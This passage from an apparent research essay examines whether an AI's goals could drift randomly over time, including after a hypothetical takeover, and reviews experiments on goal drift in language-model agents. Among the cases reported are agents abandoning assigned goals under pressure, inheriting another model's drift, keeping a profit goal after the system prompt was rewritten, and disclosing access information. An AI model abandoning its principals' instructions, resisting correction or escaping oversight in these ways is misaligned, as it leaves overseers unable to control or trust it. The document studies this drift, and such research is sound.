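The experiments added all the noise at once, but a drifting AI might repair itself as it changed. If it checked its competence after every small random change and reversed any change that did damage, it would stay capable. Its goals could still drift if the checks did not cover them. Chen and colleagues mention a theory that paths of consistently good performance connect different well-trained networks. A self-repairing AI might follow such a path well outside the basin around its starting point. This would satisfy premise 4, and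 it resembles the path that Clymer and colleagues need for their alignment drift hypothesis. It is unknown whether such paths connect networks with different goals.

### Drift through memory and reflection

If an AI kept backup copies of its weights, the weights would have little random noise in them. Its goals would be more likely to change through what it learned, what it wrote in its memory and what it concluded when it thought about its values.

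An AI's memory can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Peng and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. They scored safety on a scale up to 100, averaged over a model and its noisy variants. An early version of Mistral-7B scored 74 with its usual system prompt, 21 with none and 86 with LLaMA2's. An AI's notes to itself could have a similar influence, and a wide basin in weight space would not protect against this.

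Evidence about fine-tuning may not apply to memory either. Gröger and colleagues found that when a model learns from examples in its prompt, its internal changes depend more on the particular input than they do after fine-tuning. The part of those changes shared across inputs was also nearly at right angles to the shared part that fine-tuning produces. Both kinds of learning can lead to similar behaviour, but a safeguard that worked for one might not work for the other.

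Reflection is even less like noise, because each step depends on the meaning of the one before. An AI that concluded that rules are for weaker minds might reinterpret its other values to fit that conclusion and record the result for next time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such changes. The AI could stay fully competent while its goals changed a great deal, which makes premise 4 much more plausible for reflection than for random noise. But premise 3 requires the drift to be undirected, and drift through reflection would not be.

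If drift works mainly through characters a model has learned, it would also have far fewer effective dimensions than the model has weights. The AI would be more likely to take on a character familiar from human writing than a goal picked at random from all possible ones. This could bring its goals closer to human concerns without making them safer, because human writing contains many characters who hate people as well as many who care about them.

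## Measured goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have measured drift directly in language-model agents, which work through long tasks by calling software tools and reading the results. They usually give an agent a goal, pressure it towards a different goal over many steps, and score how far its actions depart from the first. So far, agents have mostly kept their goal or moved towards something specific, such as a pattern in their own history. This looks more like mean reversion than a random walk, but the experiments are too short to rule out a slow underlying random walk.

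### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They told the agent in the system prompt either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading, and every stock on offer suited one goal or the other. For 30 steps, the agent received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change.

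The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

All four models drifted. Agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal.

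In a harder test, agents had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then switch to minimising emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they kept pursuing profit after it ended. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest cases it was slightly worse at selling its old stocks.

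To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. This mostly reduced the drift, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies, as if the agent were copying its past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, an agent's history makes it more likely to keep doing what it has been doing, which would not happen in a random walk.

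The score would be a poor detector of undirected drift. It counts movement away from the goal but sets movement the other way to zero, so an agent that fluctuated evenly around its normal behaviour would still appear to drift. If the fluctuations were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04.

### Drift inherited from a weaker model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Its score depends only on the current portfolio, from 0 if all the money is in the right stocks to 1 if it is all in the wrong ones, so an agent that drifts can recover. Over 30 steps of pressure towards lower emissions, with ten runs per model, every newer model kept to its profit goal apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o-mini, included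 for comparison, drifted.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from another model. They received the full history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, then managed the fund for ten more steps with the same goal and pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drifted behaviour and generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini needed a prompt that explicitly told it to reconsider existing investments. All the takeovers used the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the ten repeats don't show how much the result depends on the history.

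This test helps distinguish the drift models, because only mean reversion predicts a recovery. GPT-5.1 behaved as if it were reverting to the written goal. Qwen3-235B moved further from the written goal, as if the history had changed the goal it reverts to.

An agent's own history can have the same effect. After the agents had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

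Menon and colleagues also tested agents that managed the queue in a hospital emergency room. The agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, so a low drift score meant leaving critically ill people to wait. Messages pressured the agents to abandon this goal by reporting deaths and warning of negligence. Most of the newer models resisted, and when models took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

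Training can also pull an agent toward particular values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, a coding agent based on GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency ahead of security, while the code contained comments in favor of security. At first the agent broke the instruction in none of its runs, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it did so in all of them. Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted away from protecting privacy, so the direction of the pull depends on the model.

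### Longer tasks

Agents in late 2026 can stay on a task for hours. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from an empty folder, typically taking 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the model. A language model then judged whether actions sampled from each quarter of a run still served the task. Over full runs, 96% to 100% of the sampled actions did. On the largest tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in every quarter, and Kimi K3's score rose from 84.5% in the first quarter to 96.2% in the last.

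GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its initial plan towards the end, but nearly always to do work that still served the goal. Nobody pressed these agents to pursue a different goal, so the experiment tested only whether they would forget the original one.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a much longer test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. These loops resemble an absorbing state, but the agent is stuck because it has stopped acting competently, not because it has chosen to freeze its goal. They are evidence against premise 4, which requires the AI to stay capable.

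### Does divergence settle?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, make the most explicit case for mean reversion. They compare a model's predictions of the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation and serves as a stand-in for behaviour that fits the goal. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions at turn t is Dₜ. Their model of how it changes is

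Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

where g is a systematic bias, such as the effect of imperfect memory, η is random noise of limited size, and δ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal.

Researchers tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and the smaller Qwen2-7B. In one task, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns in a formal style while new requests pushed it to be chatty. In the other, it played a customer of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing steadily. In the customer task, reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%.

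Dongre and colleagues derive a limit on how far divergence can stray from its long-run level, but they assume mean reversion, meaning that the gap shrinks by a constant factor each turn, apart from noise. The derivation therefore does not show that a pull toward that level exists. They present the result as a way of interpreting the data and not as a general proof.

The evidence comes from fitting a straight line, Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ, to the measurements. The slope b distinguishes several kinds of behaviour:

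| Slope b | Behaviour of the divergence |
|---|---|
| 0 | random walk, with a steady trend if a is not zero |
| between −1 and 0 | gradual return to a fixed level |
| −1 | independent fluctuations around a fixed level |
| between −2 and −1 | overshoots that shrink |
| below −2 | overshoots that grow |

Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for the larger Llama and −1.43 for the smaller one. A slope near −1 means that the divergence at one turn barely predicts the divergence at the next. Measurement noise around a constant level would produce the same slope, and such noise could also hide a slow random walk. With reminders, the smaller Llama's slope was −2.44. Taken literally, that slope implies that fluctuations would grow by 44% every turn, so the divergence would not settle at a stable level.

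The fits also seem to use very little data. The published rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce, and an eight-turn conversation has seven turn-to-turn changes. A true random walk that short would usually give a negative slope too, typically around −0.5, because the fit compares the walk with its own average. A negative slope is therefore weak evidence of a pull.

A model's behaviour can also keep changing while its divergence from GPT-4.1's stays constant, just as someone can walk round a city while staying 15 kilometres from its centre.

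Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tracked the position of models' replies as well as distance. They had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, and represented each reply as a list of 384 numbers. The conversations began in a shared region, but each model then moved to its own, even when the copies weren't assigned opposing roles. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

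This looks like mean reversion towards an anchor that differs between models. However, when two different models talked, each tended to move towards the other's region, so the anchor was not fixed. A dominant AI might talk mostly to its own copies, so the debates between copies would be the closer comparison. But the numbers measure the content and style of the replies, and a model can change its style without changing its goals.

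### Agents with lasting memory

Memory that persists between tasks gives drift more time to build up. An experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed the self-description of an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini from cautious to decisive and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Restoring the original description did not restore the original behaviour, so the description was too weak to override the memories.

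Some agents also rewrite their own memory, tools or procedures. *SEABench* (2026) pairs such agents with copies that cannot update themselves and gives both the same long series of assistant tasks, with no attacker involved. In one case, the updated agent disclosed access information that the copy kept private.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their stated values. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters, from helpful to ruthless, in a world where water was scarce. Each character had a permanent description of its original values and a copy that it could edit. In nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their editable descriptions, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

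Ng and colleagues can't tell whether these changes came from training, from scarcity or from a prompt that asked agents to compare their old and new selves. They also don't know whether the agents' actions changed. Revisions were rare, and many agents died before making any. In one set of three runs, only 3 of 75 agents survived.

### Telling a slow random walk from mean reversion

A better experiment would start many identical agents, run them without pressure and track how far apart their goals spread. That spread would level off under mean reversion but keep growing under a random walk, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) illustrates.

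A simple way to tell a random walk from mean reversion is to double the length of the runs. The variance between agents doubles under a random walk, but under mean reversion with a pull of κ per step it is multiplied by 1 + e^(−2κt), where t is the shorter length. For a pull of 0.1% per step, the variance grows 1.82 times between steps 100 and 200, which is hard to distinguish from 2, but only 1.14 times between steps 1,000 and 2,000. For a single feature of the goal measured without error, an 80% chance of detecting the difference from a random walk at the 5% significance level would take about 1,800 repeats of the shorter experiment or 60 of the longer one. The stock-trading experiments used 10 or 20 repeats, mostly of 30 steps or fewer.

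Running a study for longer does not help if it takes few measurements. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, tracked word meanings for eight weeks on MoltBook, a forum for AI agents. They found no significant link between the size of one week's change and the size of the next, but eight weekly snapshots give only seven changes to compare.

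Measurement error needs to be separated from drift. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) distinguishes random changes in a hidden state, which carry forward, from noise that affects only a single observation. Researchers could estimate this noise by copying an agent at one moment and questioning the copies several times. *ContextEcho* (2026) uses such copies to measure drift in coding sessions without disturbing the original. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) counts a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent.

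The measure must also be able to register continued drift. A score between 0 and 1 eventually levels off even if the agent's goals follow a random walk, and a test that offers only a choice between profit and emissions can't detect drift toward a third goal.

Such runs might need to last for months. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the public evidence is much stronger for tasks with a clear end than for obligations that last weeks or months. The stock-trading experiments also tested only goals the researchers had written into a prompt. An agent can abandon an instruction because of values it learned in training, even if those values haven't changed, so a test of value drift would have to track the learned values.

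All these agents also worked for people who had trained and could correct them. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a separate model to supervise an agent and intervene when a minor subtask displaced its main goal. With about one intervention per task, the agent's average score on seven question-answering tests rose by 6.7 points. After a takeover, people could no longer provide such a supervisor.
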